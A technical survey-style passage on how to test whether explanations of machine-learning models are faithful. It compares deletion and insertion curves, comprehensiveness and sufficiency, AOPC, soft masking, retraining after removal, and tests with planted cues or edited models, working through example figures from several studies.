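If either of two words is enough for the model's prediction and a ranking misses one of them, deletion reveals the mistake. Insertion does not, because adding the other word already raises the probability. If the model needs both words, only insertion reveals the mistake. This is a good reason to report both curves, even when they use the same mask.

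*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) nevertheless prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and tests inputs close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image, such as a black rectangle. This advantage applies only to the early steps, since a full deletion curve also ends at an empty input. Stopping the curve early would keep more of the test close to the real image.

*Making Sense of Dependence* also reports that sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add useful secondary evidence sooner. An explanation method can thus score better on one curve just by producing finer or coarser maps.

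### Step size and starting probability

The area also depends on how many tokens the test removes at a time. With one token per step, the classifier above gives a deletion area of 0.29 for the ranking C, A, B and 0.55 for A, C, B. If the first step removes two tokens, both rankings score 0.39, because A and C are removed together and their order has no effect. Removing all three at once gives every ranking an area of 0.50.

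Smaller steps preserve more of the ranking but require more runs of the model. A 20-step curve for 1,000 texts takes 20,000 runs for each explanation method, plus 1,000 runs on the unmasked texts. Comparing the curve with those of ten random rankings adds 200,000 runs. Attention-output similarity takes far less compute when the mask acts in one layer, because each new score only requires rerunning that layer.

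Deletion areas can also mislead when two models start with different levels of confidence. If one model gives its prediction a probability of 0.55 and this never changes as tokens are removed, its deletion area is 0.55. If another starts at 0.99 and falls steadily to 0.20, its area is about 0.60. The first result looks better because the area is lower, even though removing the tokens had no effect on that model's prediction.

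*Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* (Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh, 2026) corrects for this by subtraction. Its model detects four kinds of damage in photographs of the retina and produces an attention map for each. The paper reports a "drop", which is the starting probability minus the deletion area, and a "gain", which is the insertion area minus the probability on the blurred image.

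The model was trained with and without a penalty that pushes each map towards the damage marked by experts. For hard exudates, one of the four kinds of damage, the insertion area on 171 images was slightly higher without the penalty (0.878, against 0.859 with it). But the model trained without the penalty already gave the blurred images a probability of about 0.78, against 0.68 for the other model. The gain over this starting probability was larger with the penalty, at 0.178 against 0.098.

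For haemorrhages in the same collection of images, the gain was still slightly higher without the penalty (0.403 against 0.375), but the first tenth of the pixels restored covered less of the damaged area (59% against 82%). Alghamdi and colleagues point out that the higher insertion score therefore does not come from the damage itself. This need not be a fault in the insertion test, because if the model uses regions outside the damage, a faithful map should highlight them, even though a doctor would find the map less convincing.

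### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations mark a set of words without ranking them, so there is no order in which to remove them. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two scores for such explanations, as part of a benchmark of seven language tasks in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. Agreement with these human marks measures plausibility, whereas the two scores are computed from the model alone.

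Comprehensiveness measures whether the explanation includes all the words the model needed. Let $x$ be the full text, $S$ the explanation's tokens and $p$ the probability of the class the model originally predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus S)$$

where $x \setminus S$ is the text without those tokens. A large drop counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency measures whether the chosen words are enough on their own to support the prediction:

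$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(S)$$

Here a small drop is better, and a negative value means the model is more confident with the explanation alone than with the full text.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the counterparts, at the model's output, of the deletion and retention forms of the cosine. In the A, B, C example, the explanation naming C has a comprehensiveness of 0.64 and a sufficiency of −0.18, while the one naming A has −0.15 and 0.64. Both scores favour C, and A's negative comprehensiveness shows that A counted against the prediction.

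An explanation that includes the whole text gets a perfect sufficiency score, as it does with the retention form of the cosine. A fair limit on explanation length is hard to choose because texts vary so much in length. In *ERASER*, the average ranges from 16 tokens in one task to 4,761 in another. A common solution is to take several explanations of increasing length from a ranking of the tokens and average their scores. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. This works less well for short texts. In one of their datasets, texts average 18 tokens, so 1% and 5% both amount to less than one token and test the same explanation.

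Zhao and Aletras also use versions of the scores that correct for the model's response to an empty input, an idea they credit to Carton and colleagues. Let $p(0)$ be the probability when every token vector is zero, and let $D = p(x) - p(0)$ be the most that removing the evidence would normally cost. If $D$ is positive, their definitions simplify to

$$\text{NC} = \frac{\max(0,\ p(x) - p(x \setminus S))}{D}, \qquad \text{NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\ p(x) - p(S))}{D}$$

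Higher is now better for both scores. The explanation naming C scores 1 on each, and the one naming A scores 0. But because negative drops are replaced with zero, an explanation made of words that oppose the prediction gets the same comprehensiveness, 0, as one made of words that have no effect on it. The scores are also undefined if the model's confidence in the predicted class is at least as high on the empty input as on the text, which can happen when that class is the model's default answer.

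### The area over the perturbation curve

The average drop over several removal steps is known as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace it to work by Samek and colleagues in 2016, two years before *RISE*. A common form is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}(p_0 - p_k)$$

A high AOPC is good. With many small steps, the AOPC is almost the same as Alghamdi and colleagues' drop, so it gives the same information as the deletion area, adjusted for the starting probability.

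Subtracting the starting probability does not make scores comparable between models. In the ten-token example, both models start at 0.9 and end at 0.1, but the best possible deletion area is 0.22 when either word is enough and 0.14 when the model needs both. The models combine evidence differently, so a perfect ranking for one can score worse than a perfect ranking for the other. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows this with small artificial models and warns that it undermines comparisons in many influential studies.

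The remedy is to rescale the score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could achieve on that input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

For the A, B, C classifier, a ranking has an AOPC of 0.48 if C comes first, 0.28 if it comes second and 0.07 if it comes last. The normalised scores are 1, 0.51 and 0.

Finding the two limits exactly takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run on every subset of the tokens, and a text of 20 tokens has over a million subsets. *Normalized AOPC* therefore calls for faster measures that still allow comparisons between models. Within one model, the correction leaves the order of explanations for a given text unchanged, so it is worth the computation mainly for comparing models. It can still change which explanation method has the best average over many texts, because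 it gives more weight to texts where the limits are close together.

Researchers often compare deletion and insertion scores between classifiers. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers to concentrate on regions outlined by segmentation masks. Their heat maps had a 39% lower area under the deletion curve, and a 35.3% higher area under the insertion curve, than those of classifiers trained with rougher outlines. Both differences suggest more faithful maps, but because the maps came from different classifiers, some of the gap could reflect how quickly each classifier loses confidence on any damaged image.

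### Soft masking

Most explanation methods give each token a score, but the tests so far use only the order of the scores or a cut-off. If one method gives the word "dreadful" a score of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, they get the same result as long as the word ranks first in both. Zhao and Aletras proposed soft masking to make the test depend on the scores themselves. Soft masking hides part of every token's vector instead of hiding some tokens completely.

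Let $a_i$ be token $i$'s score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $x_i$ its input vector. The masked vector is

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i$$

where each entry of $e_i$ is randomly 0 or 1. In the sufficiency test, the chance of a 1 is $a_i$, so important tokens keep most of their entries. In the comprehensiveness test, it is $1 - a_i$, so important tokens lose most of theirs. If a vector has 768 entries and the token's score is 0.8, about 614 entries survive in the first test and 154 in the second. The formulas for NC and NS then apply as before, with the softly masked text as the input.

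Zhao and Aletras measured how often the soft and hard versions gave an explanation from a real method a better score than a random one, across four text-classification datasets and five explanation methods. Soft masking raised the average from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The improvement is clear, but the rates are still low, since choosing at random would favour the real explanation half the time. Ties count as failures here, though, so even a useful test could score below one half.

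Zhao and Aletras also meant soft masking to reduce distribution shift. They describe it as a special case of dropout, which is used to train many models. But dropout usually removes a small share of entries, while in the sufficiency test a token with a score near zero loses almost all the entries of its embedding. This is close to zeroing the embedding and has the same problems.

A more serious flaw is that an explanation can get a high score by rating every token as important. If every token has a score of 1, the sufficiency test keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test removes all of it. Both scores are then perfect, even though the explanation does not distinguish one word from another.

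Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct this by making every explanation keep the same expected share of tokens, $\pi$. They raise all of an explanation's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation, so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_i$ are the original scores and $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, while another gives them 0.32, 0.32 and 0.84. The first keeps 30% of the tokens on average and the second 49%. With $\pi$ set to 0.3, squaring the second set of scores turns it into the first, and the two explanations get the same result. An explanation that gives every token a score of 0.99 becomes equivalent to hiding tokens at random.

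Repeating the test for values of $\pi$ from 0 to 1 gives a curve, which Huang and Chan summarise by the area under it. A high sufficiency score at small $\pi$ means a few tokens are enough to preserve the model's prediction. With this correction, no explanation method was consistently best on sufficiency for the Llama and Mistral models they tested.

The corrected test draws one random number for each token rather than for each entry, so it keeps a token's whole vector or zeroes all of it. This uses the scores fairly but loses whatever protection from distribution shift partial masking provided. Because the masks are random, a stable result requires several runs at each value of $\pi$.

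Huang and Chan run the test both with attention weights recomputed after masking and with the weights fixed at their original values. Fixing the weights shows what the masked tokens contributed through their content in the original run, much as zeroing values does in a single layer. Recomputing them also includes the model's response to the tokens' absence, so it is the better way to test whether the answer would have been different without a word.

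### Choosing a target for generated text

For a classifier, the obvious quantity to track is the probability of the predicted class. A text-generating model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary at every step, so researchers have to choose which of these probabilities an explanation should account for.

The closest equivalent is the probability of the word the model originally wrote, given the same preceding words. It keeps the sign of each token's influence but misses changes among the alternatives. Huang and Chan instead compare the full set of next-word probabilities before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

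$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p_i'}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if masking leaves the probabilities unchanged and 1 if no word has a nonzero probability both before and after masking. Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and masking swaps the last two. The distance is 0.10, although the probability of the first word, which the model chose, does not change.

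The distance also does not show whether a deletion raises or lowers the original word's probability. In the A, B, C example, it is 0.48 after deleting C and 0.19 after deleting A, although the two deletions move that probability in opposite directions. Reporting the change in probability as well would show the direction.

Researchers who explain object detectors face a similar choice, since a detector outputs a set of labelled boxes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) plots deletion and insertion curves of the similarity between the original detection and the detector's output on the partly hidden image. Similarity is a reasonable measure here, as it is for an image encoder's final vector.

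For a long answer, the evaluator can feed the original answer back into the model and get the probability of each word in a single run. This saves computation only if one explanation covers the whole answer. If every word has its own explanation, each needs its own masks, so ten levels of masking for a 100-word answer take at least 1,000 runs. Averaging over the whole answer takes less computation but can hide a change in one decisive word.

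### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) proposes a different response to distribution shift. Its test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the features of every example in a dataset, removes the highest-ranked share from each and trains a new model on the altered examples. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, testing it on such inputs avoids the shift. If it is much less accurate than the original model, the removed features carried information about the correct label.

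Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data, where they knew which features were informative. When they used a ranking that put the useless features first, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features had been removed and only informative ones were left.

A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than the lack of one. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, even if the original model used only the first. *GANMEX* (2020) points out more broadly that ROAR tests a series of new models, so its results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than what the original model used. This limitation is decisive when testing whether an explanation is faithful to one particular model.

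Surprisingly, many popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings on ROAR. Cai and colleagues argue that this is partly because of how the test works. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores stay in the data. These features count as evidence against the predicted class, but they can still help a new model identify it. For example, a patch of fur that suggests "wolf" more strongly than "dog" lowers the probability of "dog", but if the rest of the picture is removed, the patch still narrows the options to those two animals.

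With softmax, a feature that raises the correct class's logit can still get a negative score. If a feature adds 0.5 to the logit for "dog" and 1.5 to the logit for "wolf", the probability of "dog" falls relative to "wolf". Cai and colleagues prove that a feature's score is negative when its effect on the correct class is weak compared with its average exponential effect on the other classes.

They suggest keeping the highest-ranked features and removing the rest, so that a good explanation leads to high accuracy. In one comparison, which used integrated gradients and removed 90% of each image's features, the new model was over 20% more accurate when the highest-ranked features were kept than when they were removed. The explanations had therefore found useful features, though ROAR had obscured this. Ranking features by the absolute value of their scores also fixes the problem with negative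 features, but not the one with redundant features.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation that retraining takes. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight explanation methods at five levels of removal, with three repeats, which required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, so the comparison used the much smaller CIFAR-10. Almost no one has the computing power to retrain a large language model 120 times.

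Cai and colleagues reduce the computation by starting from the original model and adjusting only its final classification layer. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual passes through it, their method is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps the test closer to the model under study, since the earlier layers don't change. But those layers still receive damaged inputs, so the method brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was supposed to remove.

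### Two uses from 2026

*Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) used deletion and insertion to study two models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. One model fills in a missing word in a sentence about the patient's diagnosis, and the other is an ordinary BERT classifier. The first was more accurate, at 83% against 81%. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ranked the words by integrated gradients and measured how far masking or restoring the top-ranked ones moved the probability of dementia, with positive numbers supporting the explanation.

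| Model and test | Top 5% of words | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in model, deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| Fill-in model, insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| BERT classifier, deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| BERT classifier, insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |

Restoring words that supposedly indicated dementia made the more accurate model less likely to predict dementia. This is a good reason not to use those highlights as clinical evidence, and it shows that an accurate model can have unfaithful explanations. The deletion results are harder to interpret because the test tracked the predicted probability of dementia for all 48 transcripts, half of them from healthy people. If that probability is already close to zero, removing evidence of dementia can hardly lower it, so the average effect would be small even for a perfect explanation.

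Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde define insertion as restoring the chosen words to a text in which they are masked. If the rest of the text were intact, the insertion score would equal the deletion score. The two scores differ widely, so other words are presumably masked in the starting text too, and some of the insertion effect may come from how the model responds to a mostly masked transcript.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heat maps for classifiers of silicon wafer defects. For a small vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which multiplies attention maps across layers. For three other networks, they used Grad-CAM, a gradient method. When they set pixels to zero, the area under the deletion curve was 0.211 for the transformer and 0.432 to 0.525 for the others. The transformer's lower area seems to favour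 attention as an explanation.

When they blurred the pixels instead, the order of the models reversed. With zeroed pixels, RISE, which treats every model as a black box, scored about 0.1 for all four networks, better than either attention rollout or Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues sensibly conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the model and the mask as well as the explanation method. RISE's advantage may again be partly circular, because it builds its maps by dimming pixels towards zero.

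### The tests compared

The tests in the table below suit different purposes. For an explanation of a model's answer, the deletion and insertion curves are a better starting point than cosine similarity because they measure the answer itself. If the explanation doesn't include a ranking, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be used instead of the curves. Cosine similarity is more useful for a narrower claim about which tokens one layer used, especially if later layers might compensate for the loss of those tokens.

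| Test | What it masks | What it measures | What a good score means | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output similarity, deletion form | The explanation's tokens, often in one layer | Cosine between attention outputs | Low: the output's direction depended on these tokens | The change may not affect the answer |
| Attention-output similarity, retention form | All other tokens, often in one layer | Cosine between attention outputs | High: these tokens nearly reproduce the output's direction | A small change in direction can reverse the answer |
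| Deletion curve | Tokens in steps, most important first | Probability of the predicted class | Small area: the top-ranked tokens supported the answer | Depends on the mask and the starting probability |
| Insertion curve | All tokens, then restores the most important first | Probability of the predicted class | Large area: the top-ranked tokens are enough for the answer | Overlooks missing redundant words and starts from an unnatural input |
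| Comprehensiveness | The explanation's tokens | Drop in the predicted class's probability | Large drop: the model needed these tokens | Small drop if other words carry the same evidence |
| Sufficiency | All other tokens | Drop in the predicted class's probability | Small or negative drop: these tokens are enough | Rewards long explanations, while short ones leave an unnatural text |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Growing shares of the top-ranked tokens | Average drop in probability | Large: the top-ranked tokens supported the answer | Its limits differ between models, and finding them is costly |
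| Soft masking | Random parts of each token's vector, according to its score | Change in the output | Large change when removing important parts, small when keeping them | Rewards high scores for every token, unless all explanations keep the same share |
| Retraining after removal | The top-ranked features in the whole dataset | Accuracy of a newly trained model | Large fall: these features carried information about the label | Tests new models instead of the original, at great cost |

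## Checking the test itself and reporting the result

Each of these tests gives a score to any explanation, even a useless one, so researchers need further evidence that a good score means a faithful explanation. Nobody can directly observe what a model relied on, so there is no known answer to compare the explanation with. Researchers can build cases in which they know the answer, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that what counts as faithful then depends on how they built the task.

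### Random explanations as a floor

A test should at least prefer real explanations to random ones. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turned this into a score called diagnosticity. If explanation $u$ is more faithful than explanation $v$, the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ is the probability that $F$ also prefers $u$:

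$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

They had no pairs with a known order, so they took $u$ from a real explanation method, such as LIME or integrated gradients, and gave the tokens in $v$ random scores. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier, using three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news) and two classifiers (BERT and a convolutional network). The table gives the averages over the datasets.

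| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with the probability as tokens are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Share of tokens to remove before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation of each token's score with the probability without it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
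| Whether removing the top token changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which score well and need few runs. The last metric scores badly mainly because removing one word rarely changes the answer, so both explanations usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

The percentages are hard to interpret because some real explanations may be worse than random ones. If this were true of a quarter of the pairs, a perfect metric would score only 75%, about what comprehensiveness scored. Chan and colleagues prove that the error is no larger than the share of such pairs, and assume this share is small. The comparison also favours tests that remove tokens, because one of their explanation methods is occlusion, which gives each word the comprehensiveness of a one-word explanation.

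Basu and Chakraborty found that many explanations were no better than random. Their *ICE* benchmark keeps the top fifth of the tokens, deletes or replaces the rest, and first measures how much of the prediction survives. This is essentially Zhao and Aletras's version of sufficiency, which corrects for the model's response to an empty input. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 chance of being positive. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50, so the two words retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction.

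The benchmark then repeats the calculation for $M$ random token sets of the same size, usually 50. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. A p-value comes from the number that do at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{M + 1}$$

An explanation that beats 46 of 50 random sets has a win rate of 92%, but its p-value is 5/51, or 0.098. A high win rate on one text can easily be luck, so the average over many texts is much more informative.

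Fifty random sets are also too few for judging texts one at a time, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/51. Basu and Chakraborty correct for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which here limits the expected share of false positives among significant results to 10%. With 500 texts, either at least 99 count as significant or none do. With the 100 random sets they used for BERT, the minimum is 50 texts, or 10%. In their BERT results, most explanation methods have no significant texts, and the three nonzero shares are 11.4%, 33.2% and 57.4%. Some of the zeros may therefore come from using too few random sets.

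For the seven language models, the win rate under deletion was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. On the "gorgeous" sentence, for example, the gradient method picked "a" for one Llama model and did worse than every random set. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations anti-faithful, but six of the 18 win rates were within three points of 50%, so "no better than random" describes those six more accurately.

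The Llama model's 44-point drop in win rate from deletion to replacement was the extreme case. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text task, the median gap between the two masks for attention-based explanations was only 1.7 points. Other choices can affect the win rate just as much. Changing the wording of GPT-2's prompt raised the win rate of its gradient explanations on one task from 14.7% to 68.6%. For German texts, the win rate of GPT-2's attention explanations rose from 47% to 67% as the explanations grew from a tenth of the text to half of it.

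Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with human judgement. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they measured how much each explanation overlapped with the words people had marked as evidence. This overlap's correlation with the win rate was between −0.02 and 0.03 for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. They conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are unrelated.

That conclusion is too strong. In their test of prompts, GPT-2 got 31% of these questions right with the standard wording, no better than guessing among three answers, so there was little reason to expect it to rely on the same evidence as people. Mistral's gradient explanations had a win rate of 50.7%, so there was little faithfulness for human judgement to correlate with. The comparison also left out the two Llama models, which had the highest win rates on this task under deletion. The result is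 still a good reason not to use agreement with people to check a faithfulness score.

### Planted shortcuts

Planting a word that decides the label gives a firmer standard than random explanations do. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented tokens to film reviews and to Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. In the simplest version, one token means class 0 and another class 1. In a harder version, these tokens count only if a third token is present. In another, the order of two tokens decides the label.

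They enlarged each dataset by 20% by copying randomly chosen texts, inserting the tokens and setting each label according to the rule. They trained one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original, then tested both on new texts in which only the planted tokens determined the label. The first model got at least 99.7% right in every case and the second got 50%. The first model must therefore have learned the shortcut, and nothing else in those texts revealed the label.

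A faithful explanation should rank the planted tokens highest. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, as a range over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Explanation method | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline for BERT | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
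| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

(For integrated gradients, the baseline was BERT's mask token and the BiLSTM's unknown-word token.)

For BERT, the simplest method, gradient length, was the best. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test with fluent replacements also favoured it over integrated gradients, which makes both results more credible. But a small change, averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length, cut the precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Methods that did well on the one-token shortcut also did not always do well on the harder ones. All the figures come from a single training run.

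The checks are weaker evidence for two-token shortcuts. If every test text contains both tokens, a model can score 100% by using only the one that names the class. To discourage this, Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens into ordinary training texts without changing the labels. Testing the model on texts with only one of the two tokens would show whether this had worked.

Bastings and colleagues used their models to rank explanation methods, but researchers can also use them to test a faithfulness metric. A good metric should give a higher score to an explanation that identifies the planted token than to one that identifies other words. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a planted token determines the answer by itself, while the evidence in ordinary text is usually spread over many words.

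### Disagreement between metrics and the self-consistency objection

Metrics can rank the same explanations very differently. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a network classified the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked last of four on sufficiency but first on the share of tokens needed to change the answer, and occlusion's ranked the other way round. One example does not show how often such conflicts occur.

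Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, found similar conflicts between tests of the explanations a model writes for its own answers. They ran existing tests on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples each. For one seven-billion-parameter Llama model on one task, the share of explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test.

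GPT-2's answers hardly changed when the input or the written reasoning did. As a result, it scored 100% on the two tests of reasoning that reward an unchanged answer and 0% on the three that reward a changed one, all on the same task.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with one another. A model could produce its answer by one process and its explanation by another, and the two could still agree. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it. They propose CC-SHAP, which they also describe as a measure of self-consistency. It estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then takes the cosine between the two lists of contributions.

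Basu and Chakraborty accept the limitation. They say *ICE* measures behavioural faithfulness, meaning whether the chosen tokens affect the prediction, and that this is still the most practical kind of test for models with billions of parameters. Their argument defends the practicality of the tests but does not answer the objection.

Explanations that list tokens, which Parcalabescu and Frank did not study, allow a better test. Removing a highlighted word directly tests whether the answer depended on it, without relying on the model's account of itself, but does not show how the model used the word.

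The objection, taken literally, does not apply to attention-output similarity, which measures something inside the model. But Parcalabescu and Frank add that even with access to a model's internals, it is unclear how closely two processes must match for an explanation to be faithful. We therefore can't conclude from a cosine of 0.95 that the match is close enough.

### Models edited to have a known reason

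When metrics disagree, a model with a known reason for its answer can show which is right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, call their version of this test Causal Diagnosticity. They edit a model in two ways that lead to the same answer for different reasons. For example, one edit changes Rihanna's occupation in the model to researcher, and the other changes it to lawyer. Both edited models should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first model. A metric's score is the share of such pairs in which it ranks the faithful explanation higher.

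The tests of metrics for written explanations used a Qwen model and a Gemma model on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps. In the main experiments, the edits were made through the prompt, without changing the models' weights. The table covers all eight combinations of model and task.

| Metric | Lowest and highest score | Scores above 0.5 |
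|---|---|---|
| Rewording the reasoning | 0.51–0.61 | 8 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.32–0.94 | 6 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.35–0.90 | 5 of 8 |
| Adding mistakes to the reasoning | 0.41–0.60 | 4 of 8 |
| Replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.27–0.82 | 4 of 8 |
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.29–0.75 | 2 of 8 |
| Whether the explanation helps predict the answer | 0.01–0.08 | 0 of 8 |
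| Inserting a word and checking whether the explanation mentions it | 0 | 0 of 8 |

Rewording beats the random baseline of 0.5 in all eight combinations, although Zaman and Srivastava state that no metric does. The difference is never large and is statistically significant in only five combinations.

The metrics with scores near zero give yes-or-no verdicts. These verdicts are usually the same for both explanations, and ties count as failures, so the low scores do not mean that the metrics rate unfaithful explanations higher. When Zaman and Srivastava made the dots test yes-or-no as well, its score for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.01. A metric that gave each explanation a random yes or no would score 0.25, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for yes-or-no metrics.

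CC-SHAP's high scores should also be read with caution. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often each edited model found the faithful explanation more probable than the unfaithful one. The models did so nearly always for fact-checking but less than half the time for analogies, the task on which CC-SHAP got both its highest and its lowest scores. When an edit fails, nobody knows which explanation is faithful, so the score means little.

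*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) found similarly poor results on a larger benchmark. Its tasks were designed so that the answers reveal which intermediate steps a model must have taken, which made it possible to label 3,066 chains of written reasoning from ten models. Most metrics were close to chance. The highest AUC was 0.70 for whole chains and 0.59 for single steps.

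A metric can give a statistically significant result and still be wrong about which model's reasoning is more faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gave two models hints that changed their answers, then checked how often the written reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. As judged by four language models, it did so 89.4% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a DeepSeek model. One of the metrics under test blocks attention from the answer to the reasoning and measures the change in the answer's probabilities. It found a highly significant difference between the two models but ranked them in the wrong order. Other metrics ranked them correctly, but this is weak evidence in their favour because a useless metric would have a 50% chance of doing the same.

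### Testing attention-output similarity on a planted word

No published study appears to have tested attention-output similarity with planted words or edited models. The closest check is in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, which tested Value Zeroing on sentences where grammar makes one word decisive. The paper also trained a simple classifier on each layer of BERT to predict from the blank's vector whether the missing word should be singular or plural. The classifiers tended to do better in layers where Value Zeroing gave the decisive word a higher score, with a rank correlation of about 0.65. This supports a related use of the cosine, but it compares only a dozen or so layers and does not grade an explanation produced by another method.

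A direct test could combine planted words with the idea behind Causal Diagnosticity. Each film review in a set would contain two invented cues, the first either "zib" or "zob" and the second either "dax" or "dox". One model would train on labels that follow the first cue, and another on labels that follow the second. In both cases, the other cue would be random, and the label should be independent of the review's original sentiment.

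The next step is to check that each model learned its own cue. When the cues conflict, the first model should follow "zib" or "zob" almost every time, and the second should follow "dax" or "dox". This is stricter than only requiring high accuracy, because a model that used the wrong cue would fail.

The main test uses new reviews in which the cues agree, so that both models give the same answer for different reasons. Masking each cue in turn gives two cosines per model. In the first model, masking "zib" should lower the cosine more than masking "dax", and the reverse should hold in the second. The score is the share of reviews in which the correct cue has the larger effect, averaged over both models. The retention form keeps one cue at a time and counts how often the correct one gives the higher cosine.

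An invented word may have an unusual value vector, so masking it could change the attention output whether or not the model uses the word. Using two models removes this problem, which a single planted word would leave. A measure that responded only to how unusual "zib" is would do well on the first model and badly on the second, averaging 50%.

The best starting point is a model that has one attention layer and produces its answer at the last position. If neither cue is at that position, the cue can reach the answer only through the attention output, so the researcher knows what the layer had to use. In a deeper model, the planted cue is still the known reason for the answer, but layer 9 may not read it from the cue's own position, so a cosine near 1 at that layer may be correct. Testing every layer, and repeating the test with the cues masked before the first layer, would help separate these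 cases.

With 400 reviews, a useless measure would score between 45% and 55% in about 95% of experiments. The test also needs several training runs, because adding reviews does not show how much the result varies between models. Computing comprehensiveness on the same reviews would show whether the cosine adds anything. If comprehensiveness found the right cue in 98% of reviews and the cosine in 70%, there would be little reason to use the cosine to explain answers.

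Harder versions of the test could include two cues that are each sufficient, or a cue that counts against the answer. The cosine should not show that the latter cue opposes the answer, because it only measures how similar the attention outputs are with and without the cue. This expected failure is a useful check on the experiment itself.

### What to report

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an explanation as faithful only with respect to a particular model, set of interventions and error tolerance. On this definition, readers cannot tell which claim a cosine similarity supports unless the mask is reported with it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note recent calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible and falsifiable.

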